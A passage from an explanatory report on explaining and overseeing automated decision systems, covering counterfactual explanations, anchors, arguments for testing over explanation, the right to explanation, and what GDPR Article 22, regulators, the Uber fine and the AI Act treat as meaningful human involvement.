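Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the desired score, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered data and the person's real data x. The number λ sets how much reaching the desired score matters. The program gradually raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough. Searches that start from different random points can find different answers, and a deployer can offer several of them.

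The answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance, since euros and missed payments have different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. A change in income then counts for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to communicate.

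They demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance in raw units, the closest profile with an average predicted grade had an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. When they used the formula above, the closest profile had the same earlier grades as the student and an exam score of 34.9.

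For two Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have mattered even if a counterfactual does not change it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

The altered data should also describe something that could exist. In image classification, a similar search can find barely visible changes that put the picture in a different category. "If these few pixels were slightly darker, the model would label the picture an ostrich" may be true, but it explains very little. Wachter and colleagues thought researchers would have to solve this problem before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for images.

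### Two true explanations of one refusal

The loan applicant has a z of 0.1 and needs 0.847. The lender could truthfully give her either of these explanations:

- If your income had been about 65,000 euros, we would have approved the loan.
- If you had had no missed payments, we would have approved the loan.

If she hears the explanation about income, she will probably conclude that she earns too little, and she has no reason to ask about her credit record. If she hears the one about missed payments, she will know something is wrong, because she has not missed any. Whoever picks the counterfactual influences whether she discovers the error.

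The distance formula leaves this choice to the lender. The average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, so presumably more than half have none. The median absolute deviation is then zero, and because the program can't divide by zero, a developer has to set another weight by deciding how many euros of income equal one missed payment. With years in the job fixed, the nearest counterfactual is a clean record if the developer chooses less than about 3,000 euros, and the higher income if the figure is more than 6,000. Between these values, it is an income of 53,000 euros and one missed payment. The developer may never think about wrong records when choosing the weight, but a lender that would rather avoid complaints could choose it with that in mind.

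Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since a single one may concern facts that are correct and impossible to change. They also want counterfactuals to help people check their data for mistakes. This is one reason their search treats the inputs as independent of each other. When somebody enters a debt in the wrong file, nothing else in that file changes.

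There are more direct ways to find a wrong record. The ICO's guidance distinguishes a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for a decision, from a "data explanation", which covers the data used to make it. A data explanation would show the applicant the three missed payments whichever counterfactual she received. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect data errors, and would let people subject to a decision test a limited number of changes of their own.

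### Conditions that are enough for a decision

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the decision, while an anchor describes conditions that are enough to keep it the same, almost regardless of everything else. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced Anchors in 2018, and Freiesleben and colleagues list the method with LIME and counterfactuals as a standard type of explanation.

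The search starts with single conditions that are true of the person, such as "at least three missed payments". For each one, the program generates many cases that meet the condition but differ in other ways, runs the model on them, and counts how often the decision stays the same. It adds conditions to the most promising candidates until one meets a set standard, such as the same decision in 95% of cases. If several meet it, the program chooses the one that applies to the most people.

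An anchor for the loan refusal might be "income of at most 50,000 euros and at least three missed payments". The lender's formula refuses everyone who meets these conditions and has spent 12 years or less in the job. If at most 5% of the generated cases have more than 12 years in the job, the anchor meets the 95% standard. It would also alert the applicant to the missed payments. But an anchor doesn't show her how far she was from approval, and it can be long if the decision depends on many inputs at once.

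### What lenders use

Attribution methods are the most common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 81% of those using AI had some explainability method. The most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks the inputs by how much they matter to the model in general, and Shapley values (64%). More than half of firms used at least three methods. Even so, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, largely because of models from outside suppliers.

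The European Central Bank held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, partly by measuring how much each input contributes. Some could name the main risk factors behind an output but not describe the full decision process. The banks had no shared understanding of what explainability means in practice.

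Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the banks in these workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring. The scores from such models change in steps, so finding counterfactuals requires a different search from the one Wachter and colleagues used on neural networks. Singh and colleagues also say that most of the banks used explainability tools to monitor their models' performance, but caution against generalising from such a small sample. These tools seem to serve the banks' staff at least as much as their customers, whereas Wachter and colleagues proposed explanations mainly for the person affected.

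### Recourse and its expiry date

Researchers have developed counterfactual methods mostly for recourse, which aims to help someone get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote describe two moral arguments for providing it. One is that people can plan their lives only if they understand how institutions will respond to what they do. The other is that recourse gives people real options, so they need advice they can act on and several choices, since people differ in how much time and money they can spend.

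Wachter and colleagues' own examples show why a counterfactual may not be usable advice. They trained a network to predict diabetes risk, and one of the resulting counterfactuals was that a patient's risk score would be 0.51 if her serum insulin were 154.3. A patient can learn from this what her score depends on, but not what she should do. Developers can make the advice more practical by restricting the search for counterfactuals, for example by not letting it change someone's age or place of birth, or by only letting the number of years in a job go up.

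Changing one factor can also change another. If the loan applicant moved to a better-paid job to earn the advised 65,000 euros, her years in the job would reset to zero. Her z would be −2 + 3.25 − 0.9 = 0.35, and the lender would refuse her again. She would need about 75,000 euros in a new job. To give better advice, the lender would have to model how one change affects another. Wachter and colleagues consider this extremely difficult to do accurately and explain to a lay audience, but they think counterfactuals are useful without it.

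Restricting the search to practical changes makes things worse for this applicant. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so a sensible recourse program would advise her to earn more or stay in her job longer, and would leave out the one counterfactual that would have revealed the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as advice that changes a person's real chance of repaying as well as her score. If it changed only her score, the lender would approve loans that it later loses money on.

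A counterfactual describes the current model, so even good advice can become outdated if the lender retrains the model before the applicant reapplies. Suppose she gets a raise to 65,000 euros in her present job and applies again a year later. Under the old formula, her z would be 0.95, enough for approval. But the lender has seen more defaults among people with missed payments, and the new formula subtracts 0.4 for each one instead of 0.3. Her z is now 0.65, which corresponds to a 66% chance of repayment, and the lender refuses her even though she did what it advised.

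None of the banks in the ECB workshops let its models keep learning after deployment, so their advice should hold until someone replaces or updates the model. A lender could tell applicants how long it expects the advice to hold, or promise to judge them by the old model if they follow the advice within a certain time. Researchers have also studied how to make recourse robust, meaning that it still works if the model changes somewhat, but this usually requires the person to do more. The applicant would have needed an income of about 69,000 euros to pass under the new formula. If the lender had never retrained its model, she would not have needed the last 4,000.

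## The case for testing classifiers instead of explaining them

Some philosophers and lawyers think a deployer is justified in using a classifier if it is reliable, meaning that it gives the right answer often enough on the kind of cases it will face. Testers can establish reliability for an opaque model as easily as for a scorecard, because they only have to compare its outputs with what happened. Readable models and post-hoc explanations both aim to show how a classifier reached its output, which these critics think is the wrong thing to ask for. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" and would rather face the trade-offs directly.

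### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors often know a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though researchers are still unsure how it works. The drugs' effects on patients justify prescribing them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees with London that it makes little sense to demand an explanation for every automated clinical decision when so much of medicine is already opaque.

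London also gives examples of explanations that did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because of a theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but trials eventually showed that it was false. London argues that if a hospital picks a less accurate model because people can follow it, some patients will have missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests as a result.

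On this view, the asthma rule from the pneumonia project was right about the question the model's data could answer, which was how patients fared given the intensive care that those with asthma usually received. It would have been a mistake to use the rule to predict who would be in most danger without that care. London therefore wants regulators to approve each system for a specific use, much as they approve a drug for a specific illness. Before doctors rely on a system, researchers should compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients.

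This is much more demanding than the usual machine learning test, in which developers check the model's predictions against records they set aside. The asthma rule would have passed that test, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care too. A trial could have exposed the problem, but only by letting the model influence which patients the hospital admitted. Reading the model was quicker and put nobody at risk. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

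### Whether people meet the same standard

Unlike an opaque model, a doctor or a judge can give reasons for a decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) doubt that these reasons reveal much about how people decide. They quote a researcher who says a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed applicant than to an unshaven one. The checker would probably not mention clothes when explaining the decision, and might not know they mattered. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

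In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might reduce accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues consider this requirement a double standard, since nobody expects a judge to describe what went on in her brain.

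They would prefer explanations like those people give each other. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we might explain that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A complete record of her brain states would contain far more information but be much less useful. They think an explanation of a classifier's decision should likewise name the few considerations that mattered and leave out the internal workings. They support a right to explanation and object only to the amount of detail that some proposals demand. This puts them closer to the defenders of post-hoc explanation than to London.

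Ordinary people also seem to apply the double standard. In three experiments that Bonezzi (2022) describes, participants demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI than from people. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument that it is a mistake into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that we should hold algorithms to the higher standard in some situations. Even if the first premise is true, the second is doubtful, because we could respond to the opacity of people by asking for more transparency from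 both. A faulty classifier can also repeat the same error for everyone who applies for a loan, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants that officer sees.

### Testing for discrimination

Classifiers may be easier than people to test for discrimination. Suppose a woman sues a company that did not hire her for a sales job. The manager who rejected her may lie about the reason or may not know it, and nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a man's name on the application. Investigators can run that test on a classifier. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that this should make discrimination easier to prove, even though nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code.

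Investigators can also examine how the company built the classifier. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores the applicants, from the "trainer", a separate program that produces the screener from past data. Someone must first choose which past cases the trainer learns from, which facts about applicants it may use, and which outcome it should predict. Each of these choices can disadvantage women. If the company chose to predict sales revenue, for example, investigators can ask whether that was a reasonable measure of a good salesperson. If none of the choices explains the gap between men and women, the gap may come from disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

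Checking only whether a model uses race or sex can be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants need recommendation letters from teachers, some of whom are racially biased. A model given each student's race can learn that students from one group get better grades than their letters suggest, and correct for this. Without that information, it will pass on the teachers' bias.

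Such testing requires access to the classifier, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to keep the training data and every other component of the classifier, and to make these available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Testing of this kind overlaps with explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if one fact about an applicant were different. Investigators ask the same question about many applicants to find a pattern.

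### What an average leaves out

The case for testing depends on a step from the classifier's overall record to the individual decision. The first half of this step is sound under certain conditions. As Huang and Grote explain, results on test data are a good guide to how a model will perform in practice if the test set is large enough and the people in it come from the same population as the people the model will judge. If a model gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right, the margin of error is about

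1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

so its accuracy for that population is very likely between 94.6% and 95.4%. This calculation is the same whether or not anyone can read the model.

A classifier with 95% accuracy can still perform very poorly for some people. For example, a benefits office might use a classifier to find overpaid claimants, and test it on 10,000 past claims that staff investigated fully, including 500 from seasonal workers.

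| | Claims | Wrong classifications | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 9,500 | 285 | 97% |
| Seasonal work | 500 | 215 | 57% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The office can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although the classifier is only slightly better than a coin toss for seasonal workers. A smaller test could easily miss this. A test of 400 claims would include only about 20 from seasonal workers, and the measured accuracy for those 20 would usually fall between 35% and 75%.

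Supporters of testing can reply that the office should report its results separately for each group. That would help if someone thought to count seasonal workers as a separate group. But more than half of the wrong classifications are of people in steady work, for whom the reported accuracy is excellent. None of these 285 people could tell from the results that they were among the 3% classified wrongly.

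The results also go out of date when the population changes. Suppose a large factory closes and the share of seasonal workers among claimants rises from 5% to 20%. The overall accuracy is now

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 57% = 89%

The classifier now gets 1,100 of every 10,000 claims wrong instead of 500, although nobody has altered it. The office will notice only if it keeps investigating some claims fully. Some researchers use explanations to detect failures like this. Huang and Grote report that others consider explanations a sanity check at best, and think developers would do better to prepare the data more carefully or use methods that flag cases unlike those in the test.

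Lenders face another difficulty, because their test data come only from borrowers they approved. The results are therefore least informative about rejected applicants, who have the most reason to complain. To fill this gap, a lender would have to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

Even a perfect test result would not help the loan applicant whose file lists three missed payments on somebody else's debts. Her score would still depend on those payments even if exactly 52.5% of the people to whom the lender's formula gives a 52.5% chance of repayment did repay.

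### A right to know the rules

The most influential argument for a moral right to explanation is in Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), and it doesn't depend on explanations making classifiers more accurate. The paper describes how Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

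Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. She calls the interest here "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to influence the rules, plan one's life around them, and get mistakes corrected. People need these abilities most when an institution has power over them and they can't realistically avoid it, as with a welfare agency or the credit system.

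This argument largely avoids the objection that it sets a double standard, because it applies to human institutions too. One of Vredenburgh's main examples is Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom officials arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge.

The right she defends would require decision-makers to state the main rules they apply and the reasons for them, and to say what generally causes the outcomes they care about, such as repaying a loan. They would not have to trace how the model processed one person's data. An Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments shows why this can be enough. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work, the program would count them as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and calculate that they owed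 money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case. Testing the program against payslips would have revealed the same flaw, but the people receiving the debt notices could not have run that test.

One objection is that people need only evidence that something went wrong, which may be easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no such help, and they are unlikely to see that they have grounds to object unless they know why an employer thinks a test result matters.

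A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one may be too complicated for most people, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people general rules and free experts who help apply them, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply when the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm or withholds something people are entitled to. She would allow vaguer explanations for benefits such as jobs.

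### Objections to the right

Taylor accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that opaque systems can provide the kind people need. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, we may also want to know why the bank considers this relevant. A loan history might show how responsibly someone handles credit, or it might just be a sign of wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. A classifier has no reasons of its own, and the company behind it may keep its reasons secret. Giving such reasons would also require far more openness than anyone has demanded of bank managers or actuaries. Taylor would therefore judge automated systems by their outcomes, though she leaves open how well this would protect individual autonomy.

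Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that the most plausible versions of a right to an explanation are either superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what their supporters want. They see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

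Errors in credit files are not rare, but they support Karlan and Kugelberg's position as much as they challenge it, because people can find these errors without an explanation of the formula. The Australian debts better support Vredenburgh's position, because the yearly incomes on record could be correct and people had to know the rule to see what had gone wrong.

Huang and Grote report an objection from Grote and Paulo (2025) that most people lack the statistical and professional knowledge to interpret an explanation of an algorithm correctly. If so, people would have to rely on experts to check the system, as they already do with science. The free experts that Vredenburgh proposes partly answer this objection, but her proposal then depends on somebody paying for them.

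Others think that people are owed explanations, or something close to them, for different reasons. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they judge, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, a lender could wrong an applicant by giving her case too little thought, even if its decision was correct. Seth Lazar argues, in Taylor's summary, that the people who authorise the use of political power must be able to determine that officials are using it legitimately, which they can't do if the system is opaque. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw (2025) holds that a decision-maker can justify an algorithmic decision only by giving the reasons for that particular decision, which would mean that no test result could be enough to justify it.

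*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) brings together the arguments from fair procedure and concludes that deployers should avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the outputs. Deployers may use opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as somebody can still explain the decision itself. For instance, a lender could use an opaque model to pick out applications that need a closer look, then have a loan officer decide them on grounds the officer can state.

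## The case for a human decision-maker, and what the law counts as meaningful involvement

Requiring a loan officer to decide on grounds the officer can state makes the decision explainable and puts a person in charge of it. On the last of the four main views, people must make certain decisions about other people, or at least be able to reopen them, whether the model is readable or opaque. Even if the invented lender published its formula and proved that it predicts repayment well, supporters of this view would object if nobody looked at the applicant's case before refusing her.

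### Why a person should decide

Nobody can foresee every situation when writing a rule or collecting training data, but a person reviewing an unusual case can often see what happened, or ask. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, gives several examples. A fraud classifier might flag a payment that looks enormous only because of a misplaced comma, or an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. A program that monitors warehouse staff might mark someone as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist appointment.

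A better classifier might avoid some of these mistakes, but it could not replace mercy. Suppose the loan applicant really had missed three payments while she was in hospital. A reviewer might think the missed payments reveal little about whether she will repay in future, and more data could confirm or refute that prediction. By contrast, a benefits officer shows mercy by letting a recent widower keep an overpayment that the officer agrees he owes. A developer could add an exception for widowers, but the next person might face a hardship that no rule lists.

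People also want someone to be responsible for a decision, and an official, unlike a classifier, can be asked to justify it and can face consequences for it. However, blaming the reviewer can backfire. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewers may be afraid to override a recommendation in case it later proves correct. Reviewers who wrongly override the classifier can't point to its output as an excuse, unlike those who wrongly follow it. The EDPS also warns deployers not to use a human reviewer to deflect accountability. It therefore makes more sense to have the reviewer give reasons and keep the deployer responsible for the result.

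The third reason is the dignity of being heard. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes how a civil servant used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home, whereas both sides now have to rely on an online form. Even if the family receives the same payment either way, the home visit let them explain themselves to someone able to understand them. This is close to the duties of consideration that Grant, Behrends and Basl defend. Many people seem to share the concern, since 91% of UK adults worry that computers could make important decisions without human input, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). But a hearing does little good if the official has no power to change the decision.

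The Dutch authority also notes that human reviewers have prejudices, can struggle to weigh many factors at once, and can find their reasons hard to put into words. An interviewer may feel that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learn that an algorithm gave the candidate's cover letter a 9. The interviewer's doubt could come from experience or from prejudice, and it is difficult to defend against a precise number. Officials may also show more mercy to people who remind them of themselves. Cohen and colleagues propose involving people mainly on appeal, partly in response to such inconsistency.

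### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, turns this view into a legal rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so companies must comply even if nobody invokes the right.

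The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the three exceptions, which let a company fully automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

If a person is meaningfully involved before the decision, Article 22 does not apply, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) confirms. If nobody is, the person affected may be able to demand a human review afterwards.

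This gives deployers a reason to exaggerate human involvement. Suppose the lender pays an officer to click "confirm" on every refusal and then claims that its decisions are not solely automated. If the claim succeeded, the applicant would have no real review before the refusal and no right to one afterwards under Article 22, which is worse than open automation. European regulators' joint guidelines therefore state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". People can also use the right to a later review only if they know about it. The trade publication PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know about it.

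### When a score is already the decision

Often one organisation computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

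The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. According to a Dutch government summary published by the Staten-Generaal (the Dutch parliament), the score can be the decision even if a person takes the final step.

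The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not bind the agency, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. Suppose the invented lender had bought its estimate of 52.5% from an agency, and its officers refused everyone below 70%. The agency would have made an automated decision about the applicant without hearing from her, and would need to rely on one of the three exceptions.

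The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Refusing almost everyone with a low score is enough, but it is less clear whether the reliance is still strong enough if officers approve one such applicant in five after looking at bank statements. PPC Land reports that authorities have since acted against other automated credit checks. Austria's regulator ruled certain credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and a Berlin court upheld an order in August 2026 against a solar company that checked people's credit automatically before visiting their homes.

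The same problem arises inside a single organisation. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating, according to the EDPS. The EDPS recommends that deployers presume a system is automated wherever staff rely on it heavily, but offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

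### What makes involvement meaningful

The most detailed tests of meaningful involvement come from the Dutch authority and the UK regulator, the ICO. The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025, keeping the four parts of the consultation text: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had replaced Article 22 in UK law. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

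The table combines the main criteria from the Dutch consultation text and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The examples in the last column are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the lender could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer may overrule the classifier and feels free to do so | Officers who approve someone the formula refused have to answer for any default |
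| Competence | The reviewer understands the decision and the classifier's limits | Officers assume that credit records are always correct |
| Time | The workload allows a proper look at each case | Each officer must confirm 200 refusals a day |
| Access to the facts | The reviewer sees the data behind the output and can consider other relevant facts | The screen shows only "52.5%, refuse" |
| A real possibility of a different outcome | The review comes before the decision takes effect and can change it | The refusal letter goes out before anyone opens the file |

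An officer who confirms 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it advises organisations to look at how many cases reviewers handle and whether they have daily targets. The ICO's criteria do not include workload, but it says the list is not exhaustive.

A reviewer can lack authority even with obvious grounds to object. In one Dutch example, a monitoring program emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. The EDPS gives a real case from 2020, when England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory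 group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The ICO says the criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Merely entering the data does not count as involvement, and neither does designing the classifier, because designers work long before any particular case arises. Sufficient involvement can still be modest. In the ICO's example, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

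An officer with plenty of time and full authority could still have refused the loan applicant because of the three missed payments in her file, and that would probably have counted as meaningful involvement. The Dutch text goes somewhat further, since it says reviewers should have room to add relevant facts and may sometimes need to contact the person. One phone call about the missed payments would have exposed the mistake. The authority adds that such enquiries can themselves burden people, so reviewers need training in when to make them.

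The authority also suggests ways to stop review from becoming routine. Reviewers could decide some cases before they see the classifier's output, so that the organisation can compare their decisions with it. The organisation could also mix in random cases that the classifier did not select, so reviewers can't assume that every file is suspicious. A neutral display may help too, because a red risk score can make someone look guilty before the reviewer has read anything.

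According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance also calls for monitoring how often reviewers override the system. This rate needs to be read alongside the system's error rate. A reviewer who never overrides an excellent classifier may be doing a good job. But if a careful audit found that 5% of the lender's refusals were wrong, and officers had reversed only 0.5% of refusals, they could have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

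### A click on "reject"

The ICO tested its idea of meaningful involvement on employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. Most told the regulator that the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice these employers were making solely automated decisions.

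The ICO's case study involves a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. Because there are many applications, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates received a human decision from the same manager in the same process.

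A deployer can't show that human involvement is meaningful just by describing its procedure. In the ICO's findings on recruitment, involvement was weakest for rejected candidates, who had the most to lose from a wrong score. Official figures may therefore understate how common automated decisions are. In the ICO's impact assessment, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and 10% of large ones did. The ICO attributes this partly to the many systems that keep some human involvement, but its recruitment findings give reason to doubt how much of that involvement is meaningful.

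### The Uber drivers

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. It is the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to regulators, no human was involved in the deactivations.

The case started in France, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the regulator in 2020 on behalf of drivers who had lost access to the platform, and added to the complaint in 2021. The complaint covered 171 drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023, for failing to inform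 drivers properly, and 290 million euros in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

The new decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and it temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. A driver without an account could earn nothing through Uber, so the effect was clearly significant. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

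Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports that the software treated some drivers as fraudulent, for example because it concluded that they had taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Both can have innocent explanations. A driver might take a longer route because of a closed road, and a person who asked could find this out before cutting off the driver's income. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

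Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told reporters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's findings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone. Uber also says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped.

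The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers. The law caps fines of this kind at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025, and PPC Land calculates that the cap is therefore roughly 1.78 billion euros and the fine about 46% of that.

Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026. The outcome is hard to predict. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then.

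Even if the fine stands, it may not settle much about borderline cases. The regulators found that no person took part, so they did not have to judge whether anyone's involvement was meaningful. Regulators would face that harder question, as the ICO did with the hiring managers, if a company's staff glanced at each suspension before approving it.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

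- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which resembles the regulators' tests under the GDPR. The main difference is that Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A system could meet Article 14 by giving staff the means to intervene, yet its decision about a particular applicant could still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender would have to comply with both articles.

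Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but it only requires that overseers can remain *aware* of automation bias. Someone can know about a bias and still be subject to it, so experiments are needed to determine whether reviewers resist wrong outputs.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment adopted that year moved them to December 2027, so for now European lenders have to look mainly to the GDPR.

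### From a prohibition to safeguards

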